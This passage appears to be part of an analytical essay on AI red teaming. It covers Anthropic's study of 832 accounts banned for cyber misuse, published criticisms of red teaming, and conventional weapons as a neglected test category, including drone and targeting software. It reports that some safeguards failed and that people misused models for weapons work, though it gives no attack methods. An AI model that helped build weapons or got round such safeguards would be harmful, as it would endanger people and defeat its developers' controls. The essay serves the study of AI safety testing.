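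Anthropic analysed a larger sample of 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. This sample is more useful for counting, although it too includes only people the company caught. Anthropic concluded that technical skill no longer separates high-risk users from low-risk ones, and that how users organise the AI's work now matters more. A threat model that ranks attackers by skill therefore needs revising.

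The predictions must also predate the records. Anthropic's tests of drone software match the recorded cases, but the company chose to test drones partly because of those cases, so the match doesn't show whether it could have foreseen them.

### Three criticisms, and what has changed since

Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI red teams examine models and neglect the organisations that build and use them. They want red teaming at seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At inception, the team would ask whether the problem needs AI. The rescue company's own review has a gap at the retirement stage. The ministry's licence ends after 12 months, but nobody has decided who will then delete the pictures and search logs, which show where people were on the mountain.

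A developer can fairly reply that it can't inspect every customer's organisation, and that tests of a model are easy to repeat. Majumdar and colleagues also concede that methods from computer security may not suit systems whose answers vary from one attempt to the next. Practice was already changing when they wrote. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by Microsoft's red team, describes the aim of red teaming as imitating real attacks on complete systems. DARPA has since awarded contracts to test military vehicles this way. Both efforts extend the test from the model to the product, but few teams yet examine the customer's chain of command or the seller's bonus scheme.

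In 2024, Feffer and colleagues asked whether AI red teaming was "security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without making them much safer. All six exercises they compared exposed problematic or risky behaviour, but none led the developer to withhold the model. They suspected that an internal team may never recommend withholding a model because it has a conflict of interest, while outsiders who might recommend it often lack the power to make it happen. They accepted that private red teaming can help companies, and noted that each exercise had revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. But they objected to presenting red teaming as the answer to every safety concern.

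Testing can be genuine even when the release goes ahead, since the developer may have fixed the problem first. If so, the developer should be able to point to the fix and the retest. There has been some progress. CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University, found that year's public exercise at DEF CON more procedural than the one in 2023, though it still saw open questions about how to do the work. More recently, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with tighter limits on biological research questions, because it could no longer assure the public that its models were too weak to help with dangerous work. Evidence about capability changed that product, although the same company judged the evidence and made the decision. In its misuse report, Anthropic also admits that its safeguards sometimes failed, the kind of detail that Feffer and colleagues found missing.

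The third criticism is that collections of test requests reflect their makers' ideas of harm, as Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found. One practitioner who built a collection about social stigmas kept those that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States. Another, who was working abroad, couldn't decide whether requests about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law there differed from the law at home. People who reuse a collection usually inherit such decisions. This matters most for harms that people disagree about, which are the subject of much of the research. Feffer and colleagues classified 104 papers and found that 69 dealt only with contested risks, such as hate speech, and 19 only with risks they thought everyone would recognise, such as leaks of private data.

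Every test needs some definition of harm, and a shared collection at least lets researchers compare their results with earlier work. The interviews may also reveal little about company teams, since only three of the 22 practitioners worked in industry. The study appeared in April 2026, too recently to have had much visible effect, but others had already tried to involve more people through public exercises like those Kennedy and colleagues describe. Singapore's government is now using results from the exercise it co-hosted to develop new tests. Public exercises give more people a part in finding harms, but not in deciding whether to release the product.

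### Conventional weapons as a blind spot

Comparing two teams' findings will not reveal a category of harm that neither team has on its list. Conventional weapons seem to have been such a category for a long time. Developers' safety tests concentrated on biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks, and Shoker and Dorsey, in *Testing the Limits*, object that legislation has tended to follow the same priorities. Anthropic counts cybersecurity and biology among the best-studied risks and points out that most modern conflict is conventional. It published three threat reports in 2025, but in September 2026 it described the use of Claude for weapons software as a new category.

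Developers had reasons for these priorities. An engineered disease could kill far more people than a better drone, and someone who builds drones still needs parts and explosives. Treaties also ban biological and chemical weapons, so a tester can treat almost any help making them as misuse. Armies may lawfully own most conventional weapons, and some armies are the developers' customers, so a tester who sees a model write guidance software has to know who asked for it before calling it misuse.

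Anthropic and Vals AI filled part of the gap in 2026. Anthropic ran tests of finding people and writing drone software, and Vals AI ran tests of marking targets. Anthropic also introduced classifiers to block work on weapons and powerful explosives, but it expects them to be imperfect because much of the same engineering has civilian uses.

This work still largely leaves out the person using the model. None of these tests gave an officer a model and a few minutes per target, then counted the mistakes the officer let through. Anthropic's drone tests did not measure uplift, and the recorded cases can't show it either, because the groups that worked on weapons software already had expertise and access to hardware, and we don't know how far they would have got without Claude.

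Developers also have no agreed point at which they should act. For biology, Anthropic had a threshold of danger to judge its models against, but its drone tests compare models with one another and set no such threshold. A red team can therefore report that a new model hits a simulated vehicle twice as often as the last one, and the developer will have made no commitment to respond.
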